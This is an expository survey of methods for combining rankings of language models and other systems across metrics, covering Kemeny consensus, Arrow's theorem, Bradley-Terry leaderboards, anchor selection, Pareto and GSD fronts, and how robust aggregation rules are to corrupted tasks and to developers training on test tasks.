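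Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested how well 15 models, with six prompting strategies, extracted items such as tumour size or disease type from pathology and radiology reports. Accuracy suited some items and a measure of text similarity suited others, so averaging the scores would have mixed different scales. They instead used the Kemeny consensus, which they call Kemeny–Young, to merge the rankings over items within each clinical use case, and then again over the use cases.

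Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, came first overall, but Llama-4 Maverick had the highest mean score, .81 against Mistral Small's .80. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two means, .72 to .90 and .73 to .88, overlap almost completely. Spaanderman and colleagues therefore conclude that no single model had a significant advantage, so the data don't show which rule picked the better model.

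### Computing the consensus

The obvious way to find the Kemeny consensus is to compute each possible ranking's total disagreement with the input rankings. Five systems have 120 possible rankings and ten have about 3.6 million, which a computer can check quickly. Twenty have more than 10^18, and listing every ranking of the 354 configurations of Garces Arias and colleagues is infeasible.

Dwork and colleagues proved that finding the Kemeny consensus is NP-hard even with only four rankings to merge. So no known method is fast on every large case, though some can be fast on many of them.

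The Kemeny consensus is hard to compute only when the pairwise majorities contain cycles. Without cycles, the evaluator can compare each pair once and sort. With cycles, the evaluator can often narrow the search because the Kemeny consensus meets what Dwork and colleagues call the extended Condorcet criterion, which says that if every system in one group beats every system in another, the whole first group ranks above the second. The evaluator can therefore split the table into such groups and search for the best order within each one. If the only cycles among 50 systems are within one group of six, there are 720 orders to check.

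Colombo and colleagues use the rank sum as a quick substitute for the Kemeny consensus. They cite a proof that the resulting ranking's total distance from the input rankings is never more than five times the minimum. This bound is loose, and in the running example the rank sum's total is only 8, against a minimum of 7.

Another distance, the Spearman footrule, gives a better guarantee. It adds up how many places each system moves between two rankings, and it is never smaller than the Kendall distance or more than twice as large. Dwork and colleagues showed that the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance can be found quickly by matching systems to places, and its Kemeny cost is at most twice the minimum. If the systems' median ranks are all different and fill the places from first to last, sorting by median rank also finds this ranking. The median ranks of A to E are 1, 2, 4, 3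 and 5, which gives A B D C E, also the Kemeny consensus in this example.

Their other suggestion, local Kemenization, takes little computation and works on any starting order. It builds a new list from the top down, moving each added system up past its neighbour for as long as a majority prefers it. Starting from the rank-sum order B A D C E, it places B, then adds A below it and moves A up because two of the three aspects favour A. Nothing else moves, and the result, A B D C E, is again the majority order. The procedure guarantees that any Condorcet winner ends up first and that no swap of two neighbours would reduce the total number of pairwise disagreements with the input rankings, though a larger rearrangement might.

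### The consensus as an estimate of a true order

The Kemeny consensus also has a statistical reading. Suppose the systems have one true order *σ*, and each ranking *τ* in the profile is a noisy copy of it. The Mallows model makes a copy less likely the further it lies from the truth:

*P*(*τ*) is proportional to exp(−*θ* · *d*(*τ*, *σ*))

where *θ* is positive, and larger when there is less noise. For several independent rankings, the probabilities multiply and the distances add up. The true order that makes the observed rankings most likely is the one with the smallest total distance, which is the Kemeny consensus.

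The same model follows from assuming that each pair is reversed with probability *p*, below one half, and discarding results that do not form a ranking. Each extra disagreement then divides the likelihood by (1 − *p*)/*p*. With *p* = .2, the majority order in the example has four times the likelihood of the rank-sum order, because it has one fewer disagreement.

This model probably doesn't suit fluency, coherence and diversity. Diversity is a different quality from fluency, and their rankings disagree on seven pairs out of ten, where chance would give five on average. The model also assumes independent errors, but fluency and coherence may share theirs. It fits much better when several judges assess the same quality.

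In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models answer the same questions and then had each model rank all six anonymous answers, including its own. For each question, they merged the six rankings by various rules and compared the result with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. On a set of general questions, the average Kendall's tau was .362 for the Kemeny consensus, .348 for Borda and .322 for Copeland. The best single judge reached .291 on Kendall's tau and .313 on Pearson's correlation, the paper's other measure.

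Gao and colleagues recommend the Kemeny rule as the closest to human preferences. It leads on Pearson's correlation, but Dodgson's rule, which is less common, was slightly ahead on Kendall's tau, with .370. Tau's standard deviation across questions was about .35, so the gaps between the better rules are small by comparison. The case for merging several judges' rankings looks stronger than the case for any particular rule.

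### Arrow's theorem

Every rule so far has had some defect. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is unavoidable for rules that use only rankings. With at least two metrics and three models, no such rule can satisfy all five conditions in this table. The table gives the conditions as Gordienko and colleagues restate them for benchmarks.

| Condition | Requirement | Example of a rule that violates it |
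|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of metric rankings | Pairwise majority, if evaluators use it only on profiles that cannot contain cycles |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking without cycles | Pairwise majority on arbitrary profiles |
| Weak Pareto | If every metric puts X above Y, so does the result | Listing the models alphabetically |
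| Non-dictatorship | No single metric always decides the order | Ranking by accuracy alone |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of X and Y depends only on how each metric orders X and Y | Rank sum, mean win rate, Copeland, Kemeny |

The last row may look surprising for Copeland and Kemeny, since both are built from pairwise comparisons. For example, on Formal Logic, both rules put GPT-3.5 ahead of GPT-4 by two metrics to one when only those two models are in the table. When Qwen1.5 is added, Copeland gives all three models the same score, and an order with GPT-4 first ties for the Kemeny consensus. The metric values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and their order on each metric, have not changed.

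Raw means escape the theorem because they use more than rankings, at the cost of needing scores that share a meaningful scale.

Arrow's theorem does not show how often a violation matters in practice. In 2023, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues measured this in *VOTE’N’RANK* using GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests with 30 systems on its leaderboard. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the order of those already ranked. Over 50 runs, this happened an average of 8.0 times under Borda's rule and 2.8 times under Copeland's. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor with 22 systems, the averages were 5.4 and 0.9. Copeland's rule violates the same condition as Borda's, but much less often.

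### What changed when benchmarks were re-ranked

Vote'n'Rank mainly examined how existing leaderboards would look under voting rules. GLUE and SuperGLUE ranked systems by mean score, and by that measure models had overtaken the human baseline. The benchmarks are now of historical interest, but the results show how much a ranking can depend on the aggregation rule.

On GLUE, the human baseline was 15th by mean score. It came second under the plurality rule, which counts only first places, and under the Dowdall rule, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. It tied with two models for fourth under Copeland's rule and stayed outside the top seven under Borda. On SuperGLUE, it was fourth by mean score and first under Copeland, plurality and Dowdall.

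People had the best results on several tasks, so plurality, which counts only first places, favours them despite their poor results on others. Rofin and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have been less exhausted than the mean scores implied. One could equally say that plurality ignores the tasks on which people did badly. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that no correct ranking exists to settle the matter.

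The top of the GLUE table was otherwise fairly stable. Its leader by mean score beat each of the 29 other systems and was therefore the Condorcet winner. SuperGLUE had no Condorcet winner when all tasks counted equally, but 10 of its 22 systems could become one under some choice of task weights, if ties count in their favour.

The rules diverged lower in the rankings. Kendall's tau between the Borda order and the order by means was .41 on GLUE and .24 on SuperGLUE. For Copeland it was .23 and .08, and for minimax, which ranks each system by its worst pairwise defeat, it was −.05 and −.50. But minimax is meant to pick a winner and orders the other systems poorly. It left 21 systems on GLUE tied with others.

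### Profiles that cannot contain a cycle

Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, a condition called universal domain. Real metrics are more regular, and Gordienko and colleagues study three kinds of regularity under which pairwise majority always gives a proper order. Pairwise majority then meets all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain.

A profile is single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks one model first and, on each side of that model, ranks the others lower the further away they are. Model size is a plausible basis for the line, since running time is best at the small end, while accuracy may peak in the middle or at the large end. On the MMLU subject Human Aging, the line runs from GPT-4-1106 through GPT-4-0613 to GPT-3.5. Accuracy peaks at GPT-4-1106, output length at GPT-4-0613 and running time at GPT-3.5.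 The middle model, GPT-4-0613, beats each of the others by two metrics to one.

Single-peaked profiles have no majority cycles because, of any three models, no metric ranks the one in the middle of the line last. If the three are X, Y and Z, in that order along the line, then any metric that puts X above Y must also put Y above Z. So if a majority of metrics puts X above Y, the same majority puts X above Z, and Z cannot beat X to complete a cycle. The same argument with X and Z swapped rules out a cycle in the opposite direction. With an odd number of metrics there are also no ties, so the pairwise majorities give a complete order.

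In a group-separable profile, any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one whole group above the other, though metrics may disagree about which group is on top. Any three models therefore include one that every metric ranks either first or last. A metric that ranks this model above one of the other two also ranks it above the other, so by majority it either beats both or loses to both. The three models therefore cannot form a cycle, because each model in a cycle of three must win one comparison and lose one.

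The running example is of this kind. A ranks first on fluency and coherence and last on diversity, so it splits off from the rest. B always ranks first among the remaining four, so it splits off next. Among C, D and E, E ranks last twice and first once, so it splits off from C and D. The profile is not single-peaked, because A, C and D each rank last among the three on one aspect, so none of them can be placed between the other two on a line.

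The third condition is near-consensus, which means that no two metrics disagree on more than one pair of models. All disagreement must then concern the same two adjacent models, because if one metric swapped A and B and another swapped C and D, those two metrics would differ on two pairs. A majority decides the disputed pair, and the metrics agree on every other pair. This also works with an even number of metrics, although the disputed pair can then tie.

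### How often real profiles are orderly

Gordienko and colleagues tested the conditions on HELM's MMLU results. They chose 83 sets of three to nine models, 23 by hand and 60 at random. They paired each with all 42 possible sets of three to six metrics, drawn from four versions of accuracy plus running time and output length. Each pairing gives one profile per subject, for a total of 198,702. As a baseline, they used random rankings with the same numbers of models and metrics.

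Pairwise majority gave a ranking without contradictions in 93.65 percent of the real profiles and 66.64 percent of the random ones. Real profiles were also more often single-peaked (69 percent against 35 percent), group-separable (77 against 37) and near-consensus (28 against 5).

Most of these profiles are small. Sixty of the 83 model sets have only three or four models, and with three models and three metrics, even random rankings avoid cycles 94 percent of the time. The difference from random rankings is larger for the one set of nine models. With three metrics, majority gave a proper ranking in 80 percent of that set's profiles, compared with 14 percent of random profiles. With four metrics, where ties are possible, the figures were 58 percent and almost zero. Public leaderboards usually have many more than nine models, and the trend suggests that they will often have no complete majority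 order.

The choice of metrics matters as much. For sets of three metrics, the percentages of profiles with each property were:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Proper majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98 | 99.77 | 100.00 |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39 | 88.33 | 99.94 |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79 | 53.61 | 80.84 |

The 99.94 percent in the second row is less reassuring than it looks, because an orderly result may just mean that one quality is counted twice. Two versions of accuracy rank the models almost identically, and together they outvote the efficiency metric on nearly every pair. The majority ranking is therefore close to the accuracy ranking, and a single ranking cannot contain a cycle. Similarly, the majority order in the running example, A B D C E, is the coherence ranking. Diversity affects the result only for C and D,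 where fluency and coherence disagree.

### When there is no complete order

The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a profile can fail all of them and still produce a proper ranking. Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend a sequence of checks:

1. Rank the models on each metric and see whether the profile meets one of the three conditions. If it does, use the majority order.
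2. If it doesn't, compute the majority results anyway, and report the order if it is complete and free of cycles.
3. If there is no such order, look for a Condorcet winner. A cycle further down doesn't matter to someone who needs only one model.
4. If there is no winner either, report the Smith set, which is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it, along with the conflicting results inside the group.

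They also advise checking how far the outcome depends on the particular test questions, for instance by resampling them.

Someone who needs a ranking for only one table can start at the second step, which takes one comparison per pair. The paper's own test for single-peaked profiles is much slower because it tries every arrangement of the models along a line. But the first step protects against cycles when the weights change. A single-peaked or group-separable profile stays that way when a metric is counted two or three times, so whole-number weights that add up to an odd number cannot produce a cycle among A to E.

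With accuracy, time and length as the metrics, the 83 model sets and 57 subjects give 4,731 profiles. At least one condition held in 3,081 of them, and 3,825 had a proper majority ranking. Another 140 had a Condorcet winner but no full ranking. The checks were more useful on OpenML, where seven conventional machine-learning methods were compared on accuracy, training time and prediction time over 80 datasets. Only four datasets met a condition, but 40 had a proper majority ranking and another 21 had a Condorcet winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of methods.

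The Smith set does not narrow the choice when the cycle includes every candidate, as it does for the three models on Formal Logic. Gordienko and colleagues suggest choosing within the set according to the application's priorities, for example taking the most accurate model if accuracy is the main aim. On Formal Logic that would be GPT-4, although GPT-3.5 beats it on both other metrics.

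## Latent quality scores and sets of undominated systems

Pairwise majority can produce a cycle instead of an order, as on Formal Logic. An evaluator can guarantee an order by assuming that each system has a single hidden quality score and estimating the scores from many pairwise comparisons. Numbers cannot form a cycle, so the estimates always rank the systems. An evaluator can instead give up on a complete order and report only the systems that no other system clearly beats.

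### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives each system *i* a positive strength *γ*(*i*). The probability that *i* wins a comparison with *j* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *γ*(*i*) / [*γ*(*i*) + *γ*(*j*)]

A system three times as strong as another therefore wins three comparisons out of four. Leaderboards usually use the logarithm of the strength, *s*(*i*). The formula then becomes 1/(1 + exp(−[*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*)])), which depends only on the difference between the two scores.

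Evaluators fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable. They do this by maximizing the sum, over all comparisons, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual winner. With the fitted strengths, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose X beats Y in 30 of 40 comparisons, and Y beats Z in 20 of 30. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 6/8 of 40 is 30 and 2/3 of 30 is 20. X and Z were never compared, but the model predicts that X would beat Z in six out of seven comparisons.

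The model uses indirect evidence, so it suits large collections in which many pairs are never compared directly. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) used 13,952 pairs, roughly a third of the possible pairs within topics, to rank 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. They counted each tie as two comparisons, one won by each argument.

When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model orders systems by total wins, which is also the rank-sum order. In the running example, each aspect supplies one comparison per pair, so each configuration takes part in 12. B wins 10 of them, A 8, D 5, C 4 and E 3. The fitted scores *s* are 1.40 for B, 0.64 for A, −0.33 for D, −0.65 for C and −0.99 for E. These scores give B a 68 percent chance of beating A, although A won two of their three comparisons. B scores higher because it won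 all nine of its comparisons with the other three configurations, so the model's order, like the rank sum's, depends on which other systems are in the table.

### One score for users who disagree

LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, uses the Bradley-Terry model to rank language models from its users' votes. It previously used Elo ratings, which depend on the order of the votes. The platform more often shows users the pairs whose results should most reduce the uncertainty in the scores, and it gives less weight to votes on pairs it shows often. It displays models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap.

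In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) object that a single score per model treats all votes as if they came from one average user. Their example has six models, here numbered 1 to 6, and two populations of users. In the first population, 60 percent of users rank the models from 1 to 6 and 40 percent rank them in the reverse order. The second has ten equal-sized groups with different rankings, but every group ranks model 1, 2 or 3 first and model 6 fourth.

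In both populations, the lower-numbered model wins every pairwise comparison by 60 to 40, so the Bradley-Terry order is 1 to 6. If users try only the top three models, everyone in the population with ten groups finds their favourite, but 40 percent of users in the divided population see only the three models they like least. The pairwise totals are identical, so no method that uses only those totals can distinguish the two populations. To distinguish them, the platform would need several votes from the same person.

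*Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, an earlier approach to varied preferences, produces a separate ranking for each prompt. Haghtalab and colleagues keep one ranking but require it to be locally stable, which means that for every *k*, at most 1/*k* of users may prefer any given model outside the top *k* to all the models in it. The order 1 to 6 fails in the divided population at *k* = 3 because 40 percent of users prefer model 6 to all of the top three, more than the one-third limit. Moving model 6 to third place fixes this.

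Their method builds the list in rounds, each time adding models that suit the users whom the earlier choices serve badly. To choose a top *k*, it needs on the order of *k* comparisons from each user. The proven guarantee is much weaker than local stability. For a single set of *k* models, up to about 16/*k* of users may prefer an outside model to every model in the set, and for a full ranking the bound is about 64/*k* at best. Since a share cannot exceed 1, the bound for rankings gives no guarantee when *k* is 64 or less.

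The practical case rests on simulations, because the method chooses each comparison based on earlier answers and so could not be run on LMArena's existing votes. Haghtalab and colleagues ranked 20 leading models separately in each of LMArena's 20 largest prompt categories, then drew simulated users from Mallows models centred on those 20 rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry order violated stability for the top four and the top five. With more variation, it violated stability only for the top five, and with the most variation, it never did. Two versions of the new method were stable at every level of variation.

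These violations are few, and the simulation probably overstates how divided users are, because the same person may ask for both code and poems. Greater representation also changes what a rank means, so Model 6, in third place, is not the third-best model for a typical user.

### Comparing every system with one anchor

Comparing all pairs of models soon becomes expensive. With 22 models and 750 prompts, an LLM judge has to make 173,250 comparisons. The benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval therefore compare every model with one fixed model, the anchor, and rank the models by how often they beat it.

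The ranking can depend heavily on the anchor. In the running example, B, C, D and E each beat A on one of the three aspects, so all four tie when A is the anchor. When D is the anchor, B wins on all three aspects, A on two, and C and E on one each, so only C and E tie. Bradley-Terry scores can't recover the missing information, because when every comparison involves the anchor, each system's score depends only on its own record against the anchor.

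Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested each of 22 models as the anchor on Arena-Hard prompts, with five LLM judges. They compared the ranking each anchor produced with the ranking from comparing all pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was .96 for the best anchor, the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B, and .82 for the worst, o3, the strongest model in the set. Models near the bottom of the ranking also made poor anchors.

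The reason is that a very strong anchor wins almost regardless of its opponent. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons could not help order the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. With o3 as the anchor, an average of 45 percent of prompts were informative for a pair of models, compared with 61 percent with o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure.

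The choice of anchor affects how large a benchmark must be. To detect that one model beats another in 55 percent of the informative cases, an evaluator needs 617 such cases at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. That takes about 1,010 prompts with o3 Mini as the anchor and 1,370 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750.

The choice of anchor affected agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking at least as much as the choice of judge. Tau with the human ranking differed by .18 to .31 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the judge, and by .18 between the best and worst judges when all pairs were compared.

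Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a middling anchor, after testing it on a few prompts to check that it is informative. For three models, comparing all pairs takes no more comparisons than using an outside anchor. An anchor is middling relative to the models in the table, so one that suits one year's models may be too weak for the next year's.

### Pareto dominance

The alternative to a single score is to compare systems only where the aspects don't conflict. One system Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every aspect and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto set, also called the Pareto front.

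In the running example, B has higher fluency, coherence and diversity than C, D and E, so it dominates those systems. A has the lowest diversity, so it dominates no other system, but B doesn't dominate A because A is slightly ahead on fluency and coherence. The Pareto set on the three automatic aspects is therefore A and B.

This differs from the Smith set, which contains only A, the Condorcet winner. Under Pareto dominance, a system that is better on two aspects does not dominate one that is better on the third. The size of the differences doesn't matter either, so A would stay in the set even if its only advantage were a thousandth of a point on fluency.

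The Pareto set tends to grow as evaluators add aspects. Without ties, a new aspect can't remove a system from the set, because each system in the set already beats each of the others on at least one aspect. Adding the human ranking as a fourth aspect brings in D, which readers ranked first. With enough aspects, the set is likely to include nearly every system, because one system is unlikely to beat another on all of them.

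### Generalised stochastic dominance

Pareto dominance is especially cautious when evaluators apply it across many texts or datasets. By the definition in Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, a system leaves the Pareto front only if a single competitor dominates it on every dataset. Their example includes two classifiers, here X and Y, with an accuracy and a training speed on each of four datasets:

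| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | .75, slow | .85, fast | .91, fast | .96, slow |
| Y | .99, slow | .91, fast | .85, fast | .75, slow |

Each classifier is better on two datasets, so neither dominates the other. But if all four datasets are equally likely, only the collection of results matters. Both classifiers have results of .91 fast, .85 fast and .75 slow, and the remaining result is .99 slow for Y and .96 slow for X. Y is therefore the better choice for someone who does not know which dataset will come up.

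Generalised stochastic dominance (GSD) makes this kind of comparison precise. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) introduced it for comparing classifiers on several measures, and deliberately leaves two classifiers unranked when the evidence does not separate them. The method considers many utility functions, each of which turns all the scores of a text into one number. It admits every function that meets two conditions:

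1. If text *x* scores at least as high as text *y* on every metric, then *x* has at least as much utility.
2. If one improvement is at least as large as another, it adds at least as much utility.

The second condition needs a definition of "at least as large", which depends on whether a metric is cardinal or ordinal. Suppose one improvement goes from *y* to *x* and another from *w* to *v*. For the first to count as at least as large, it must satisfy *x* − *y* ≥ *v* − *w* on every cardinal metric. On every ordinal metric, such as a reader's rating, it must span the whole of the second, so that *x* ≥ *v* ≥ *w* ≥ *y*.

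For example, a gain of 20 points on an automatic metric and a rise from 2 to 4 in a reader's rating must together be worth at least as much as a gain of 10 points and a rise from 3 to 4. The method does not assume that a rise from 1 to 2 is worth more or less than a rise from 4 to 5, because neither step contains the other. It uses the distances between the metric's scores but only the order of the ratings.

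System S dominates system T if its average utility is at least as high as T's under every admitted function. The admitted functions include every weighted mean with non-negative weights, combined with any order-preserving rescaling of the ratings. S strictly dominates T if S dominates T and T does not dominate S. The GSD-front is the set of systems that no other system strictly dominates.

Jansen and colleagues proved that the GSD-front is never larger than the Pareto front, and it can be much smaller. They computed both fronts for the seven machine-learning methods on the 80 OpenML datasets mentioned earlier, treating accuracy as cardinal and the two running times as ordinal. All seven methods were on the Pareto front, but only random forests, a single decision tree and *k*-nearest neighbours were on the GSD-front.

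### Testing membership of the front

A front computed from 50 prompts might change with a different sample of prompts. Jansen and colleagues therefore devised a test of whether a system belongs to the front for the whole population of prompts or datasets. The null hypothesis is that at least one competitor dominates the system in that population.

The test compares the system with one competitor at a time. The test statistic is the lowest value, across all admitted utility functions, of the competitor's average utility minus the system's. Linear programming can find this value without trying every function. If the competitor dominates in the sample, the statistic is zero or higher. A strongly negative value means that the system is clearly better under at least one admitted function.

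Some negative value is likely even between equally good systems, because the search picks the function least favourable to the competitor. A permutation test shows how low the statistic can go by chance:

1. Pool the results of both systems. With 50 prompts, this gives 100 sets of scores.
2. Split the pool at random into two groups of 50 and compute the statistic for them.
3. Repeat this many times.
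4. Reject the hypothesis that the competitor dominates if the real statistic is lower than all but the lowest 5 percent of the random ones.

The conclusion that the system belongs to the front holds at the 5 percent level only if the test rejects dominance by each competitor. The individual tests don't need a stricter level to account for their number, because a single failure to reject blocks the conclusion.

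The test assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one population. Jansen and colleagues add a check that allows up to *k* of the *s* prompts to come from any other source. In this check, a random statistic counts as higher than the real one only if it is more than 2*k*/(*s* − *k*) higher, with utility scaled from 0 to 1. With 50 prompts, this margin is .041 if *k* is 1 and .083 if *k* is 2.

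### Human text against five decoding strategies

Garces Arias and colleagues applied the test to open-ended text in 2025. They took 25 prompts from Wikipedia articles and 25 from news articles, and had Qwen 2.5-7B, a medium-sized open model, continue each one with five decoding strategies: beam search, top-*k* sampling, temperature sampling, top-*p* sampling and contrastive search. Temperature sampling flattens or sharpens the probabilities before drawing a token. Top-*p* sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Contrastive search balances a token's probability against variety in the text. They also included the original human-written continuation of each prompt, for a total of 300 texts of 256 tokens each.

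There were three measures. Q*Text, an automatic score that combines coherence, diversity and perplexity, was the cardinal one. The two ordinal measures were ratings from 1 to 5 by two of the paper's authors, who did not know where each text came from. The mean scores were:

| Source of text | Q*Text | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.95 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Temperature sampling | 38.66 | 2.24 | 2.60 |
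| Top-*k* sampling | 35.06 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| Top-*p* sampling | 32.33 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| Contrastive search | 23.60 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 7.02 | 1.64 | 2.36 |

All five pairwise tests were significant at the 5 percent level, so human text belongs to the GSD-front. Garces Arias and colleagues stress that this conclusion is weak. It means only that none of the five strategies dominates human text, which does not establish that human text is better than any of them. The result is also unsurprising, because human text had the highest mean on all three measures. Each measure alone is one of the allowed utility functions, so no strategy could have dominated human text in this sample.

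On mean Q*Text score, temperature sampling ranks first of the three sampling strategies, top-*k* second and top-*p* third. Both raters' mean scores put the three in the opposite order. None of them therefore dominates another in this sample, and any full ranking depends on how much weight the evaluator gives to Q*Text.

The result for human text is also fragile. It holds if one of the 50 prompts comes from another source, but four of the five tests are no longer significant if two do. In Jansen and colleagues' OpenML study, a similar finding about one of the methods held with up to 7 of the 80 datasets contaminated. The assumption is somewhat doubtful here, because the prompts come from two different collections and the raters' standards may have shifted as they read.

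The experiment also relies on some weights. Q*Text is a weighted mean with penalties for extreme values, and its developers chose its nine parameters to maximise the correlation with earlier human ratings. The GSD test needs no weights between Q*Text and the two raters, but Q*Text already combines coherence, diversity and perplexity using fixed weights. Garces Arias and colleagues could have entered the three metrics separately, though that would have made dominance harder to establish and the front probably larger.

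### A full order or a set

The main argument for a full order is that someone usually has to choose one system. A company can deploy only one default configuration, so it would still have to choose among a set of five candidates. A set can also be too large to help, as the Pareto front was on OpenML. Jansen and colleagues recommend GSD for checking whether a new method could improve on existing ones or whether an existing one already dominates it, and they accept that GSD is not mainly a way to find the best system.

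If a report gives a set of undominated systems, nobody has to defend an exchange rate between metrics that measure different things. A full order always implies such a rate, even if the evaluator never chose one. In 2024, Garces Arias and colleagues fitted an extended Bradley-Terry model to comparisons of 354 configurations on coherence, diversity and perplexity, and it gave a complete order in almost all cases. On one dataset, two settings of contrastive search with the same Mistral model had strengths of .047 and .037. Under the basic Bradley-Terry formula, the stronger setting would win only about 56 percent of comparisons between the two. The paper warns that a complete order may be too strong an assumption, because the metrics often leave configurations incomparable, and that the model's independence assumptions may not suit benchmarks.

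An evaluator can first remove the dominated configurations and then rank the rest. In the running example, the first step leaves only A and B. Choosing between them still takes a judgment about weights, but an easy one, since A has the higher weighted mean only if diversity gets almost no weight. However, removing dominated configurations before asking any human readers would have discarded D, which the readers ranked first, because B dominates it on all three automatic aspects.

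## How easily the combined ranking changes

Every rule described so far starts from one fixed table of scores. Some of those scores may be wrong, a developer may have trained a model on the test, and a different sample of prompts would give slightly different scores. A rule can produce a stable ranking despite one of these problems but not another.

### Corrupted tasks and changed scales

Colombo and colleagues tested three rules on simulated scores for 20 systems, with 20 tasks and 20 texts per task. A system's score on a text was its true quality plus random noise, and neighbouring systems differed in quality by a fixed step between 0 and 1. The scores contain no information about the order when the step is 0, and each system beats the one just below it on about 73 percent of texts when the step is 1. Colombo and colleagues corrupted a task by redrawing its scores so that the best systems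 tended to score lowest.

They measure error as the Kendall distance between the merged ranking and the true order, divided by 190, the number of pairs. A random ranking would have an error of about .5, so an error of .75 means the merged ranking is closer to the reverse of the true order than to the true order.

| Rule | Corrupted tasks, out of 20, that produce an error of .75 |
|---|---|
| Mean of the scores | 2, 3 or 5 |
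| One-level rank sum | 5, 7 or 10 |
| Two-level rank sum | 10, 11 or 11 |

The three numbers in each row appear to come from three step sizes, smallest first.

Every task counts equally in the two-level rank sum, so corruption has to reach about half of the tasks before it reverses the order. The mean lacks this protection, and the test design also puts it at a disadvantage. The paper describes corrupted scores as always having a step of 1, even when the honest tasks have a much smaller one. With an honest step of .2, each corrupted task counts as much as five honest ones in the mean, so four corrupted tasks outweigh the other 16. If the steps were equal, the mean would also keep the correct order until about half of the tasks were corrupted. The experiment is best read as evidence that the mean is vulnerable to bad tasks with unusually large score differences.

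Colombo and colleagues also multiplied one task's scores by a constant, which leaves the ranks within that task unchanged. When scores were averaged across tasks, a factor of 2 was enough to produce an error above 90 percent, and with a larger step between systems it took a factor of 7. Multiplying a task's scores can at most make the combined ranking match that task's own order, so a task that ranked the systems accurately would not cause errors this large. The task they chose presumably ranked the systems in reverse.

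### Training on the test

A developer can manipulate scores to try to put a particular model first. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of election fraud, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Training a model on a task's data moves it up that task's ranking and leaves the other models in the same order. This is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot, which voting theorists call shift bribery. Each task has a fixed price, however far the model climbs, so a developer who pays for a task may as well take first place on it.

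Gordienko and colleagues prove that, when rankings are combined by rank sum or mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard. Finding the Kemeny consensus is also NP-hard.

This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't make any particular leaderboard safe. Using standard optimisation software, the same researchers found the exact minimum number of tasks for each of 4,507 models on a real benchmark. A fast approximate method never uses more than one and a half times that minimum, plus one task. A developer who trains on every task doesn't need to find the minimum at all.

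A more useful measure is the smallest number of tasks a given model must improve on to rank first. In the running example, suppose D's developer can raise its score to 1 on any aspect. Under the raw mean, one aspect is enough, because a diversity score of 1 lifts D's mean from .650 to .817, above B's .753. Under the rank sum, D needs two aspects. First place on fluency is the single change that comes closest, but it leaves D with a rank sum of 7 and B with 6. D also needs two aspects under pairwise majority.

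Gordienko and colleagues calculated this number for each of the 22 models on the MMLU benchmark and each of the 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 1. The middle columns give the median over all the models.

| Rule | MMLU, of 57 subjects | BBH, of 24 tasks | BBH models that need ten tasks or fewer |
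|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 19.3% |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 15.5% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 6.2% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 3.4% |

Under pairwise majority and the median score, a model that comes first on half of the tasks at least ties with every rival. The paper counts a tie as success, so no model needs to come first on more than 12 tasks in BBH or 29 in MMLU.

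Mean win rate is harder to rig because first place on a task gives a model a win rate only slightly above the leader's average. Suppose the leader on BBH beats 95 percent of the other models on an average task, while the developer's model beats half of them. Coming first on a task raises the developer's model's win rate there to 1, only .05 above the leader's. With first place on 21 of the 24 tasks, its mean win rate would be about .94, so it would need a 22nd to pass the leader. Under the arithmetic mean, by contrast, a perfect score on a task where the leader gets .60 produces a lead of .40, which can offset lower scores on several other tasks.

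The medians describe typical models, most of which are far from the top, but developers near the top have the most to gain from cheating. The last column is more informative about their models. On BBH, cheating on ten tasks could move nearly six times as many models into first place under the arithmetic mean as under mean win rate.

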